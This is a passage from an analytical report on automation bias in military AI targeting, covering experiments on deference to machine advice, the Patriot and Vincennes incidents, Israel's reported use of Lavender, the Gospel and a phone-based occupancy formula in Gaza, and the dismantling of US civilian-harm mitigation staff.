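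Participants changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds in which they received advice. Those with a moderate background in AI were the most likely to switch after AI advice, with a 25 per cent chance, compared with 20 per cent for those with the least background and 16 per cent for those with the most. Participants who had got every practice round right switched 18 per cent of the time, compared with more than 25 per cent for those who had got every round wrong.

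These figures measure reliance more than bias, because they include people who switched from a wrong answer to a right one. Many participants also had little reason to prefer their own answers, since the average practice score was 2.65 aircraft out of five, barely better than guessing.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. It compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. The analysis covered the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to work out the right answer.

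| | West Point cadets | Young public |
|---|---|---|
| Practice aircraft identified correctly | 77% | 52% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of the rounds analysed | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a predicted share of rounds in which the advice was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch after correct AI advice, as a share of the rounds analysed | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often. The third row measures this better than the second, which also counts rounds in which the AI was right. The third row comes from a statistical model that adjusts for practice scores, attitudes to AI, AI background, age and sex.

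Kahn and colleagues interpret the last row as algorithm aversion, and conclude that both groups rejected correct advice far more often than they accepted wrong advice. This conclusion looks doubtful because the totals in the analysis, 516 rounds for the cadets and 1,592 for the public, match the totals for all easier rounds with AI advice. The count of rejected correct advice therefore appears to include rounds in which a participant already had the right answer, the AI agreed and the participant kept it. The result on wrong advice doesn't have this problem, because participants had to change their answer to follow it.

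The cadets' training may explain their better performance, but the experiment can't show that it does. They knew more about AI than the public sample, and they took the test three years later, when far more people had used chatbots. They also attended an academy that selects its students, and they volunteered in return for a small amount of course credit.

The cadets also responded to how the researchers described the adviser. They switched in 8.5 per cent of cases when told it had undergone extensive testing and 4.6 per cent when told it was still in testing. The description made almost no difference to the young public. The "extensively tested" adviser was no more accurate than the other one, so the cadets were relying on a label. Kahn and colleagues take the difference as a sign that the cadets' trust was well calibrated, and outside the laboratory it is reasonable to trust a tested system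 more. In an armed force, however, the people who write such labels may be the same people who want the software used.

### When people cannot check the answer

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, gave participants a task in which they could not go back and check the images. Participants saw eight aerial images for 0.65 seconds each, four with a symbol for enemies and four with a symbol for civilian allies. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed, and the participant answered again and then decided whether to fire a missile. The researchers had programmed the robot to disagree in half of the 12 trials, regardless of which symbol was correct.

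In the first experiment, 135 students reversed their identification in 58 per cent of the trials in which the robot disagreed. Their accuracy fell from 72 per cent on their first answers to 54 per cent after the robot disagreed. In the second experiment, 423 people recruited online reversed theirs in 67 per cent of such trials, and their accuracy fell from 65 to 41 per cent, worse than guessing. Participants changed their decision to fire or withdraw about as often as they changed their identification.

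The robot's appearance hardly mattered. Students responded much the same way to a life-sized machine in the room as to a projection. Online, when a plain device gave its opinion in a text box, participants still reversed their decisions 65 per cent of the time. A yellow box on a targeting screen could plausibly have a similar effect.

The participants had some excuse for deferring to the robot. They never learned whether an answer was right, so they could not discover that the robot's advice was useless. Those who reversed their first answer had been only about 50 per cent confident in it, and the online participants rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. Deferring to a better judge is sensible, but they mistakenly believed the robot was one, even though it had told them it was fallible.

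People were much harder to mislead in the aircraft task, probably partly because they had a guide to compare with the picture. Wrong advice in that task could only mislead people whose first answer was right. If the practice scores roughly indicate how often that happened, wrong advice reversed about one in nine correct answers among the cadets and one in three among the young public. But the two experiments used different people and advisers, so they can't show how much the chance to check matters.

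Analysts can check only some of the answers that targeting software gives them. They can compare a label on a vehicle with the image underneath, but if the software estimates that a house is empty, they often have no way to check from the air.

When the robot agreed with participants, they kept their answer about 98 per cent of the time and became 16 points more confident on a 100-point scale, although its agreement was as meaningless as its disagreement. In the Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* (2025), the legal researcher Anna Greipl warns that people are likely to miss machine errors that match their own assumptions. Her example is a disabled civilian whose unusual way of walking leads software to flag a threat. An analyst who already finds the movement suspicious may treat the flag as a second opinion.

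A person who works with a biased system for long enough may stop being an independent check on it. In experiments reported in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023), people who had worked with a biased AI kept making its errors after the researchers took it away, and the errors spread to ambiguous cases. If analysts learn the same way, they would keep making a faulty model's mistakes for some time after a headquarters stopped using it.

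### Advice about whose lives to risk

Only one of these experiments with machine advice dealt with a judgement like proportionality, for which there is no agreed answer. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 US military cadets worked for three months in a simulated command centre with either a robot or a human assistant. They then had to choose how to divide deaths between soldiers and civilians in an imaginary war. Sacrificing all the soldiers would mean six million deaths in total, while sacrificing all the civilians would mean four million. The cadets could also choose one of three compromises in between.

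After the cadets made their first choice, the assistant recommended minimising total deaths, which meant sacrificing the civilians. Thirty of the 62 cadets changed their answer (49 per cent of those with a robot assistant and 48 per cent of those with a human one). The assistant then recommended the opposite, minimising civilian deaths, and 28 of the 30 changed again. Sixteen of the 30 ended with their original choice and 14 with a different one.

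In this small group, the cadets deferred to a machine no more than to a colleague. With either adviser, about half of them changed their answers to a question of principle, though the advice gave them no new facts. Being asked the same question three times may explain some of the change, since no group answered repeatedly without advice. Everyone also received the recommendations in the same order. Even so, the result is a reason for caution about software that recommends a course of action as well as forecasting harm. Where experts have no agreed standard, the institution that decides what the software recommends may influence what its officers consider acceptable.

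### The Patriot shootings

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The Patriot system tracks objects in the air and classifies them as aircraft or missiles, friendly or hostile. Horowitz and Kahn describe a chain of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated decision aid. The organisation's established practice of favouring the automatic settings made the failure more likely.

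The system classified the Tornado as a radar-homing missile. British investigators found that the system's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and had been trained to engage early and trust the system. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

The operators' psychology is only partly to blame for this, because they largely did what the army had trained them to do. Kahn and colleagues also distinguish between operators' psychology and their training. If standing procedures tell staff to trust software more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with the commanders who wrote them. A default setting can have the same effect without an explicit order. Suppose a headquarters treats a machine's nomination as approved unless somebody objects within five minutes. A distracted analyst then approves the target by doing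 nothing, whereas under a rule that requires confirmation the same distraction would delay the strike.

In a well-known case of algorithm aversion, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output.

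Both the Patriot crew, which believed a wrong classification, and the Vincennes crew, which disbelieved a correct one, thought they were under attack. People who expect an attack may be more likely to believe a machine when it indicates a threat than when it indicates there is none. Two accidents can't establish this, especially since cases where a crew wrongly expects an attack but holds its fire rarely become well known. Holbrook and colleagues found the reverse in their simulation, where participants were more willing to change their minds after identifying enemies than after identifying civilians. But those participants were in no danger, and the researchers had shown them pictures of children beforehand.

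### Time, workload, numbers and blame

Time pressure should increase deference, because agreeing with a machine is quicker than checking it. An officer with 20 seconds for each target, as some reports describe in Gaza, can check very little. Horowitz and Kahn come closest to testing the effect of time pressure. Their participants switched answers about 3 percentage points more often in the harder rounds. But those rounds had both a shorter time limit and a more obscured aircraft, and they always came last, so the effect of time alone is unknown.

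*The Timing Dependencies of Trust* (2026) reports an experiment that varied the speed and accuracy of the AI. Participants in virtual reality looked for targets from a simulated drone, and in half of the blocks the assistant gave instant feedback that was only 78 per cent reliable. The experiment is relevant to choosing between a quick tool and a careful one, but it doesn't address what happens when a headquarters cuts the time a person has to respond.

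A heavy workload could weaken checking even when people have enough time for each decision. People who review hundreds of correct outputs may stop looking for the rare wrong one. A review that Kahn and colleagues cite found more automation-bias errors when a machine was consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varied.

More accurate software can lead to more mistakes getting through if reviewers come to trust it and check less carefully. Suppose a program wrongly labels 10 per cent of the targets it sends for review, and an alert reviewer catches four-fifths of the mistakes, leaving 2 per cent. An improved program gets only 4 per cent wrong, but the reviewer trusts it more and catches only two-fifths of the mistakes, leaving 2.4 per cent. In this example, the improved program reduces the mistakes that get through only if the reviewer catches more than half of them.

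None of the targeting experiments reproduced a long shift with hundreds of decisions. Participants made 10 identifications each in the two aircraft studies and 12 in the missile simulation. Maathuis and Cools (2025), in *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations*, included mental workload in a simulated proportionality assessment, but they used a computer model without human participants and chose the starting values for trust and workload themselves. Their model illustrates how trust and workload might interact but isn't evidence that they do.

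An officer shown a casualty forecast might compare it with the cutoff without asking who counted the residents and when. The targeting experiments gave people a verdict, such as "enemy", and did not compare their responses to it with responses to a numerical estimate. The cadets' response to the words "extensive testing" suggests that a confidence score might also influence them, but none of these studies tested one.

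People usually blame others less for harm they allow than for harm they cause, according to research that Kahn and colleagues summarise. That would normally favour caution about a strike. But in a strike cell, an officer who rejects a target may have to explain why a launcher survived and killed friendly troops, while an officer who approves it can point to the software if civilians die. This difference in blame could encourage officers to agree with the machine even when they doubt it.

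In *Don't blame me* (2026), participants watched videos of drone flights and had up to seven seconds to choose an action in an emergency. The final emergency always ended in a crash, and participants then rated their moral responsibility. The experiment concerned responsibility for an accident, whereas an officer in a strike cell may fear a superior's anger at a refusal. Holbrook and colleagues told all their participants that failing to kill enemies would also lead to civilian deaths, so the effect of that instruction is unknown.

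Another experiment, *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), did study pressure to conform. Participants made 50 predictions with advice from a panel of AI systems, and the researchers recorded how often participants switched to the panel's majority view and whether they felt pressured. But that pressure came from the AI systems, whereas a military analyst may also face pressure from a commander who has demanded a hundred targets by morning and can affect the analyst's career.

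No published experiment appears to have varied command pressure and machine advice together. Kahn and colleagues (May 2026) suggested that future research test the effect of orders to over-trust AI, using teams in a laboratory. The gap matters because the two influences could reinforce each other, with a machine's recommendation giving a hurried analyst a respectable reason to do what the commander already wants.

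### From volunteers to strike cells

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of experiments on how people rely on AI, found that most used novices rather than people who do the job in question. In about a third of the experiments, the researchers simulated the AI instead of building one. The cadet studies are an improvement, but a 22-year-old student has much less experience than a seasoned targeting officer. There seems to be no later replication of the missile simulation with military professionals.

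Targeting staff have advantages that the volunteers lacked. For a deliberate strike, they may have days to study the intelligence, colleagues to consult and a lawyer who can challenge their assessment. They can learn where a particular system tends to fail. Some may also have seen the effects of a mistaken strike, which should make them more careful than students who took part for course credit.

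Other differences suggest that the experiments overestimate how well people check the machine's answers. Volunteers in the aircraft and missile tasks gave their own answer before they heard the machine's, but an analyst using Maven may first see a vehicle with a box already around it and so never form a separate opinion that could conflict with the label. The experimental advice was also wrong about half the time, and people would soon stop using a real system that poor. Staff who work with a much more accurate system have more reason to trust it and fewer chances to practise catching its errors.

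Participants in the missile simulation never found out whether they had been right. Military staff often don't either, because investigators rarely visit the site of a strike. An analyst who hears nothing more about a strike may count it as another time the software was right.

The most serious gap is that none of these experiments measured errors of omission, such as how often people stop looking for civilians because the software has not shown them any. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their design could not detect these errors, because participants could revise an answer only after receiving advice. The missile simulation did not test for them either, since the robot gave an assessment in every trial. Yet failures to detect civilians accounted for most of the deaths and injuries at the sites Khan visited.

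## What happened in Gaza when estimates were automated and limits raised?

On 7 October 2023, Hamas-led fighters attacked southern Israel, killing about 1,200 people and taking about 250 hostages. Israel started bombing Gaza within hours. Its commanders let officers put many more civilians at risk in each strike. In the following weeks, analysts used software to find suspects, track them to their homes and estimate how many other people were inside.

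Most of the evidence comes from soldiers who spoke anonymously. For +972 Magazine's *Lavender* (2024), the journalist Yuval Abraham interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers who had used AI to find targets. For the New York Times investigation *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024), reporters interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials, reviewed dozens of military records, and checked their descriptions of orders with officers who knew what the orders said. Some people may have spoken to both outlets, so the two investigations may not be independent.

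### What is known about the Gospel and Lavender

The Gospel proposes buildings and other structures to attack. Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024), drawing on press reports, lists these targets as tunnels and other military sites, the family homes of suspected militants, and "power targets", which are civilian buildings attacked to cause shock. Lavender scores people by how likely they are to belong to an armed group.

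The Israeli military confirms that it uses both the Gospel and Lavender, and names them in its account of its data technologies (IDF, 2024). In a statement quoted by Dawn, it said the Gospel uses automatic tools "to produce targets at a fast pace". But in a statement published by The Guardian, *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), it called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence and denied using any AI system that tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist.

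Israeli officers had described such a system in public. In February 2023, the head of AI at Unit 8200, the military's signals intelligence unit, lectured on a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists", which the unit had first used in Gaza in 2021. The speaker, introduced as "Col. Yoav", said his staff ranked the results and chose the threshold for an attack, but stressed that people made the final decisions. Human Rights Watch believes the tool was Lavender or something built on the same technology. In a 2021 book, Yossi Sariel, then head of Unit 8200, proposed a "target machine" to overcome the "human bottleneck" in finding and approving targets.

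The military's description may be partly right. Sixteen soldiers and officials told the Times that Lavender was a database of suspected militants' phone numbers and home addresses, and a database can store scores that another program calculated. But the military denied using any predictive system, which is hard to reconcile with the lecture.

Only the anonymous accounts indicate how far the staff relied on these tools. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* concludes that the military used them more for speed than for accuracy, but cautions that nobody can fully check the reports without access to the systems.

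### The score threshold

Lavender is trained on data about people whom Israeli intelligence already believes to be militants, and is used to find others like them. According to Abraham's sources, it gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100. Belonging to a WhatsApp group with a known militant or frequently changing phones or addresses could raise a person's score, according to The Jerusalem Post. Displaced civilians also do these things in a war.

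Human Rights Watch identifies the method in the lecture as "positive unlabelled learning". The program learns from examples of suspected militants and a much larger group of people whose status nobody has confirmed. Without examples of verified civilians, it may not learn to distinguish a fighter from a policeman who phones the same people. A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender told Abraham that the training examples of "Hamas operatives" had included civil defence workers, a mistake that would lead the program to misidentify similar people.

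Somebody has to choose the score at which a person becomes a target. In a hypothetical example, a threshold of 80 puts 1,000 people on the list, 900 of whom are fighters. Lowering the threshold to 60 adds another 1,000 people, who look less like the known militants, and only 500 of them are fighters. The list doubles, but the number of civilians on it rises from 100 to 600, and the error rate rises from 10 to 30 per cent.

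An officer identified as B. said staff lowered the threshold on days when they ran out of targets, because their superiors "really shouted" at them for more. At its peak, Lavender marked 37,000 people. B. said the number changed constantly with the definition of a Hamas operative, and that a broader definition included police officers and civil defence personnel. Another source once added about 1,200 people to a tracking system on his own initiative because the pace of attacks had dropped.

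About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred of Lavender's selections by hand and judged 90 per cent of them correct, giving the reported error rate of 10 per cent. The military then let officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining the underlying intelligence, according to Abraham's sources.

A sample of several hundred is large enough to estimate an error rate to within a few percentage points. But the result applied only to the threshold in use that day, which staff later changed. The check also tested whether people were affiliated with Hamas, a looser standard than membership of its military wing. If the checkers accepted the broad definition used in training, they would have counted some civilians as correct identifications.

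The size of the list also suggests that the error rate was sometimes higher. Before the war, American and Israeli estimates put Hamas's military wing at 25,000 to 30,000 people, according to The Guardian's *The machine did it coldly* (2024). A list of 37,000 would contain at least 7,000 people outside the military wing, even if it included every member. Some would have belonged to Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group that Lavender also covered, and the pre-war estimates may have been too low. The military denies that the database was a list of people approved for attack, and neither investigation established how many of the 37,000 were attacked.

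### Twenty seconds per target

B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, dozens of times a day, and checked only that the person was a man. The military wings of Hamas and Islamic Jihad have no women, so a woman's voice on the phone meant Lavender had made a mistake. This check would catch a militant's phone that his wife was now using, but not one he had given to a son or brother, which B. said was the most common kind of mistake.

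B. called himself a "stamp of approval", but he was following the protocol he had been given, so automation bias is only part of the explanation. He also defended the system, saying that everyone in the unit had lost people on 7 October and that he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Another source argued that in wartime it wasn't worth spending an officer's time verifying a junior militant.

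The Times found that checking varied from unit to unit. Some officers confirmed a person as a militant only after hearing him talk about his role in the military wing. Three officers said that in other units a listing in Lavender was enough. The military said that it required an independent check by an analyst, and that superiors would have overruled anyone who relied on Lavender alone. So the 20-second check seems to have been used in some units, but nobody has shown how common it was.

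### The casualty limits

The Israeli military sorts strikes into four levels of risk. Level Zero allows no danger to civilians, while Levels One, Two and Three allow up to five, ten and 20 civilian deaths. At 1 p.m. on 7 October, the high command made Level Three the standard and let mid-ranking officers use it against even the lowest-ranking fighters.

| Date | Reported rule | Source |
|---|---|---|
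| Before the war | Often no civilians, sometimes up to five, rarely ten or more | Kingsley |
| 7 October 2023 | Mid-ranking officers may endanger up to 20 civilians per strike | Kingsley |
| 8 October | All strikes together may endanger up to 500 civilians a day; withdrawn two days later | Kingsley |
| First week | Up to 15 civilians for each suspected junior militant | +972 Magazine |
| After about a week | Five, then a higher number again | +972 Magazine |
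| 5 November | Special permission to endanger more than ten in a strike on a low-ranking militant who poses no imminent threat to Israeli infantry | Kingsley |
| Late January 2024 | Special permission for nearly all strikes this deadly, except on the most senior commanders | Kingsley |

The two accounts differ on the limit in October. B. remembered a cutoff of 15 that fell to five, which "made it really difficult" to bomb a house when the whole family was home. Another of Abraham's sources remembered 20, the number in the order the Times described. Different units may have had different limits, or some commanders may have set stricter ones than the order did. B. also said that nobody really counted the people in each house in the first week. If so, the cutoff had little effect that week.

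Both accounts describe a large increase. Tal Mimran, a former legal adviser to the Israeli military, said the acceptable ratio in 2014 was one civilian for a high-level militant, according to the NZ Herald. In the American war against Islamic State, Gersten had to call his superiors for permission to risk 14 or 15 civilians.

The military allowed many more civilian deaths in strikes on senior commanders. A source told Abraham that the military authorised about 300 civilian deaths to kill Ayman Nofal, a brigade commander, in the Bureij refugee camp on 17 October 2023. B. said he and his colleagues knew they would kill more than 100 civilians in a strike on a battalion commander that December. Officers told the Times that such strikes needed approval from senior generals or sometimes political leaders.

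The daily limit of 500 civilians would have allowed 25 strikes at the maximum of 20 civilians per strike. Military officials called the limit a precaution. The legal scholar Michael Schmitt thought mid-ranking officers might read it as a quota. After the limit was withdrawn on 10 October, officers could approve as many strikes as they believed were legal.

The military acknowledged to the Times that its rules of engagement had changed after 7 October, but said its forces had followed the law throughout. The two claims are consistent because a casualty cutoff is a matter of policy rather than law. The military also says officers weigh the advantage and the expected harm separately for every target. One of Abraham's sources, A., said that in practice this weighing did not happen for junior militants, and that a man who had worn a Hamas uniform could be bombed along with 20 civilians "without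 special permission".

If A. is right, the staff treated the cutoff as an allowance. Sarah Harrison, a former Pentagon lawyer, told the Guardian that 15 civilian deaths might sometimes be proportionate, but that nobody can set one number for a whole category of targets and assume each strike will be lawful. An international law expert at the US State Department had never heard of anyone accepting a ratio of 15 to one, especially for junior fighters.

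### How the software counted people in a house

In earlier wars, intelligence staff spent a long time establishing who was in a building before an attack. After 7 October they often used a formula instead, according to 17 soldiers and officials who spoke to the Times.

1. Staff took the number of people who had lived in the building before the war, based on its size and a list of residents.
2. The military divided Gaza into 620 sectors, most of them the size of a few city blocks. It estimated how many phones were working in each sector from the signals reaching the cell towers, and compared phone and Wi-Fi use with pre-war levels.
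3. It treated the drop in use as the share of residents who had left the sector.
4. Staff assumed that the building had emptied at the same rate. A house with ten pre-war residents in a half-empty sector counted as five people.

The result was sometimes not a whole number, according to one source in Abraham's article, which Green Social Thought republished in full. The officer then compared the result with the cutoff.

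The phone data came from an official military system for tracking evacuation. In October 2023 the military showed journalists an office in Beersheba where screens displayed the 620 sectors, coloured by how fully residents had evacuated. Brigadier General Udi Ben Muha said then that the system was not perfect but gave "the information you need to make a decision". That may well have been true for judging whether most of a district had gone south, but the data are much less useful for judging whether one family stayed behind.

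Just Security's *Lies, Damned Lies, and Statistics* compares the method with a famous success of wartime statistics. Allied mathematicians used the serial numbers on captured German tanks to estimate that Germany was building 246 a month. The true figure was 245, and spies had reported 1,400. But the mathematicians were estimating a total, and their method could not have been used to work out how many tanks were in a particular barn.

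The formula spreads people evenly over a sector, although families in a war crowd together, as they did at Tokhar in Syria. The errors may cancel out across the sector, but the estimate for a crowded house that gets bombed will still be too low.

Several of the other errors made houses look emptier than they were. When the power failed and phone batteries ran out, the phones' owners seemed to have left. In May 2024 Human Rights Watch found what appeared to be the system's data in the source code of a military website. The population figures matched a ten-year-old census, taken before more than a quarter of Gaza's people were born.

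The choice of house also biased the estimates. Officers often attacked when a tracking program, reportedly called "Where's Daddy?", alerted them that a marked man had come home. A man who still sleeps at home in a mostly empty district is less likely than his neighbours to have sent his family away. The formula applied the district's average to his house without accounting for his presence, which was the best evidence the staff had about that house.

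The discount also loosened the casualty limits. If the system judged that 80 per cent of a sector's residents had left, it counted 20 people in a building that had 100 residents before the war, which met the October limit. An officer could then bomb the building under the same rules that would have prohibited the strike a week earlier, even if none of its residents had left.

Officers had better methods, such as hacking a target's phone to listen to the people around him, or tracing the phones of a building's other pre-war residents, which could take more than an hour. The NZ Herald reported that two people described software that analysed drone footage as well as phone signals. But seven officials and soldiers told the Times that there were too many targets for the more sophisticated surveillance, particularly when the targets were junior militants.

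Even an accurate count could go out of date. Eight officers described gaps of several hours between the estimate and the strike. In mid-November 2023 the air force bombed a building to kill a money changer linked to Islamic Jihad, seven hours after the last check on where he was and who was with him. He had left, and the strike killed two women.

### Comparing estimates with deaths

On 16 November 2023 an Israeli strike destroyed the Malaka family's three-storey house on the edge of Gaza City. The military said it was aiming at a tunnel. Sixteen people had lived in the house before the war. Two surviving brothers told the Times that 52 were sheltering there on the day of the strike, and drew a family tree to identify them. By their count, at least 42 died.

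The Times did not obtain the forecast for this strike, but inferred that the formula would have produced an estimate of only a handful of people, because most of the neighbourhood had left. With an 80 per cent reduction for those departures, the estimate would have been three. Even without the reduction it would have been 16, because the pre-war list of residents did not include the dozens of relatives who arrived later. The phone network had also failed several hours before the strike, so an officer who tried to trace the residents' phones might have concluded that the house was empty.

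+972 Magazine's *Israel is falsely designating Gaza areas as empty in order to bomb* (2025) offers a more direct comparison. It reports that a strike on a school in the spring of 2025 killed three times as many civilians as the military had estimated were in the building. If this is right, the estimate was too low by more than a factor of three, because some people presumably survived. The article does not name the school or give the figures behind the ratio.

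In the Nofal strike, by contrast, the staff expected an enormous death toll. A resident recalled rescuers pulling out about 50 bodies and 200 wounded on the first day, and the search continued for four more days. The final count may have been below the 300 deaths that the military had reportedly authorised. A better estimate would not have saved these people, because the commanders had approved the strike expecting such deaths.

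Few other comparisons are possible because the military seldom counted the dead. Eleven officers involved in selecting targets told the Times that the military rarely tried to count them even when it reviewed strikes, so the officers could not judge the formula's accuracy. Abraham's sources said that after strikes on junior militants, staff no longer even checked whether the target had died. In earlier wars, intelligence officers had listened to relatives' phone calls to find out who had been killed.

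From November 2023, senior officers from the American special operations command repeatedly warned their Israeli counterparts that the formula was producing catastrophically imprecise estimates. Israeli air force analysts urged colleagues in November and December to use more drone surveillance to check for civilians, but little or nothing changed for at least several weeks.

The formula was still in use in 2025. Two intelligence sources told +972 Magazine that the military had marked the part of Khan Younis where they were operating as "green", meaning no more than 20 per cent of residents remained, although many people clearly lived there. In May a strike on the city hit the home of a doctor, Alaa al-Najjar, and killed her husband and nine of their ten children. The military said it was aiming at suspects and that Khan Younis had been evacuated. By then, American officers had been warning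 about the formula for a year and a half.

### The legal defence

Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) discusses a defence by Mimran and another Israeli lawyer, Gal Dahan, who argue that AI is only a "very preliminary" step in targeting. In the official procedure, legal advisers and intelligence officers then examine each proposed target, and a commander makes the decision. This defence works well against the claim that Lavender launched the strikes, but less well against the anonymous officers, who complain about the later steps. If an analyst checks only that the target is male, and a formula supplies the number of people in his house, a mistake made at the preliminary step can go uncorrected before the strike.

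Israel has published no legal defence of the occupancy formula. Just Security suggests Israel might argue that there may have been no feasible way to get better information in the first days of the war, that a rough statistic is better than nothing, and that Hamas made precautions harder by operating among civilians. Abraham's sources partly agreed with the last point, describing tunnels under schools and hospitals and fighters who travelled in ambulances.

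These arguments are strongest for urgent strikes in October 2023. They are much weaker for strikes in 2025, and for strikes on a junior militant asleep at home, who could usually be attacked another day. Gaza is about 25 miles long and Israeli drones watch all of it, so Just Security argues that the military can't excuse a systematic failure to look at buildings before bombing them by saying that looking was unfeasible. It adds that the military could have counted the dead afterwards, without time pressure, and used the results to correct the formula.

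### How much of the harm was due to the software?

Shaldan al-Najjar, a senior commander in Islamic Jihad (not known to be related to the doctor's family), survived an Israeli attack on his home in 2014. The military telephoned two neighbours beforehand and dropped a small warning projectile on the roof, and nobody died. On 10 October 2023 it attacked him again, this time without a warning, using a one-ton guided bomb. The attack killed him and 20 members of his family, according to his brother. Israel had known about him for years and did not need AI to identify him. The main change since 2014 was in the rules, because the order of 7 October had made roof warnings optional and raised the number of civilians an officer could put at risk.

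The timing also suggests that the looser limits raised the civilian share of deaths. Unit 8200 had used its scoring tool since 2021, and Sylvia (2025) dates the first combat use of Fire Factory, another Israeli system for planning air strikes, to the same year. The sociologist Yagil Levy calculated that civilians made up 33 per cent of the dead in a short bombing campaign in 2023, before the war, down from about 40 per cent in three earlier campaigns. The share was 61 per cent in the first three weeks after 7 October (The Irish Times, *Unprecedented killing*, 2023). The civilian share therefore did not rise when the software was introduced under tight limits, though the pre-war campaigns were far smaller and nobody has reported how much the military used the tools in them.

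Much of the killing in October also came before officers got blanket permission to follow Lavender, about two weeks into the war. That month, Airwars recorded 136 strikes that each killed at least 15 people, nearly five times as many as in any comparable period it had documented anywhere. But Abraham's sources disagree about the dates. One said the mass bombing of junior militants ended after a week or two, while another said the list of people to track grew to tens of thousands only when ground troops entered Gaza, weeks later.

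The reported figures allow a rough estimate of the share of civilian deaths caused by Lavender's mistakes. A. gave an example of a house with one Hamas member and ten civilians. If 100 strikes like this each killed everyone present, and Lavender had wrongly marked ten of the men, 1,010 civilians would die. Of these, 110 would die in the strikes on the wrongly marked men. The other 900 would die beside a real militant, so a perfect list would not have saved them. If the error rate were 30 per cent instead of 10, misidentification would account for about a third of the civilian deaths.

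This arithmetic covers only the software's errors, but the software's speed probably mattered more. Eleven officers and officials said the air force used up much of its list of vetted targets within days, and without automation analysts could hardly have found thousands of junior militants to replace them. In the first seven weeks Israel fired nearly 30,000 munitions into Gaza, more than in the next eight months combined. But commanders had to approve junior militants and their homes as targets before a program that found them could be useful.

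The occupancy formula partly supports both explanations. It was software that gave wrong answers and let officers approve strikes that an accurate count would have stopped. But it was also simple arithmetic that needed no AI, and the military chose to keep it because it was fast. Sources told +972 Magazine in 2025 that they blamed the mass killing on lenient policy rather than mistakes in the estimate.

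The Arab Reform Initiative's *Data, Decisions, and Death* cites Israeli military data indicating that 83 per cent of the Palestinians killed by May 2025 were civilians. Common Dreams reported that the military confirmed the existence of the intelligence database behind this figure but disputed the numbers. If the database missed some dead fighters, the true civilian share is lower. The figure also covers people killed by Israeli forces by any means, so it is weak evidence about the effects of targeting software. *Data, Decisions, and Death* argues that AI amplified failures that already existed.

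The evidence indicates that most of the harm resulted from commanders' decisions to attack junior militants at home, accept up to 20 civilian deaths for each, use heavy bombs and stop giving warnings. The software mainly contributed by supplying enough targets, and low enough civilian-harm estimates, for officers to apply those decisions thousands of times. If the military had kept its pre-war limits, the same tools would have produced a long list of men whom officers were mostly not allowed to bomb at home.

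## What happened in the United States as AI targeting grew and civilian-harm staff were cut?

The United States loosened its rules for approving strikes in February 2025. That month the Pentagon also began to dismantle the staff it had hired to prevent, record and investigate civilian harm, while the Maven Smart System kept spreading through its headquarters. A year later, on the first day of the war with Iran, American missiles hit a primary school in the southern city of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The mistake behind the strike predated the staff cuts by years, so the cuts should not be treated as the cause.

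### The 2022 plan

Lloyd Austin, by then defence secretary, ordered a plan to reduce civilian harm in January 2022, a few weeks after the New York Times published Khan's analysis of the Pentagon's casualty files. The Pentagon released it that August as the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan, with 11 objectives and 133 actions to finish by the end of September 2025. In May 2026, the DoD Inspector General (2026), the Pentagon's internal watchdog, gave a detailed account of what had happened to the plan.

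Several of the plan's actions dealt with failures that earlier studies had found. Commands had kept civilian-harm records on separate spreadsheets, so the army began building a single data platform, which it planned to put into use on 1 October 2025. Analysts had shown confirmation bias, so the army reopened a school for "red teams", people who argue against the staff's reading of the intelligence, partly so that they would catch mistaken targets before a strike. The plan also set up the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, whose specialists the commands could call on, and the commands and armed services added their own civilian-harm posts.

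Congress had written two parts of the plan into law. The Pentagon must have a policy on civilian casualties that meets certain criteria, and it must run the centre. A defence secretary can abandon the rest of the plan but needs Congress to remove either of those duties.

By February 2025 the Pentagon had mostly completed seven of the plan's objectives and partly completed the other four. ProPublica fairly describes the plan as heading toward implementation until Trump officials stopped it, but the programme already had problems. Offices struggled to hire qualified people. The committee in charge did not settle which office was responsible for each action until December 2024, and even then some of its answers were as vague as "combatant commands", the headquarters that run American operations. Only three of the ten combatant commands could show that they had even partly included the civilian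 surroundings in their war plans.

A defence official told The Intercept that the centre was just "hitting its stride" in late 2024. The full plan therefore never operated as designed, and nobody can measure how many civilian deaths it would have prevented.

### Cuts without a decision

In February 2025 the Pentagon's acting policy chief and the army secretary each proposed abolishing the centre or shrinking it drastically. The army secretary also wanted to scrap the plan and the Pentagon's civilian-harm policy. In May the Pentagon asked Congress to repeal the law that requires the centre, and in June it proposed cutting money and posts across the programme in its budget request.

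Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, had still not announced a decision on the proposals by April 2026, but his subordinates had already scaled back civilian-harm work without a signed order to end it. An official at one command told the DoD Inspector General that the command had largely given up its civilian-harm staff and duties by March 2025. An official at another did not want to spend resources on a programme that might soon change. The army stopped paying for the data platform and the red-team instructors. As of September 2025, the steering committee had not met since December 2024.

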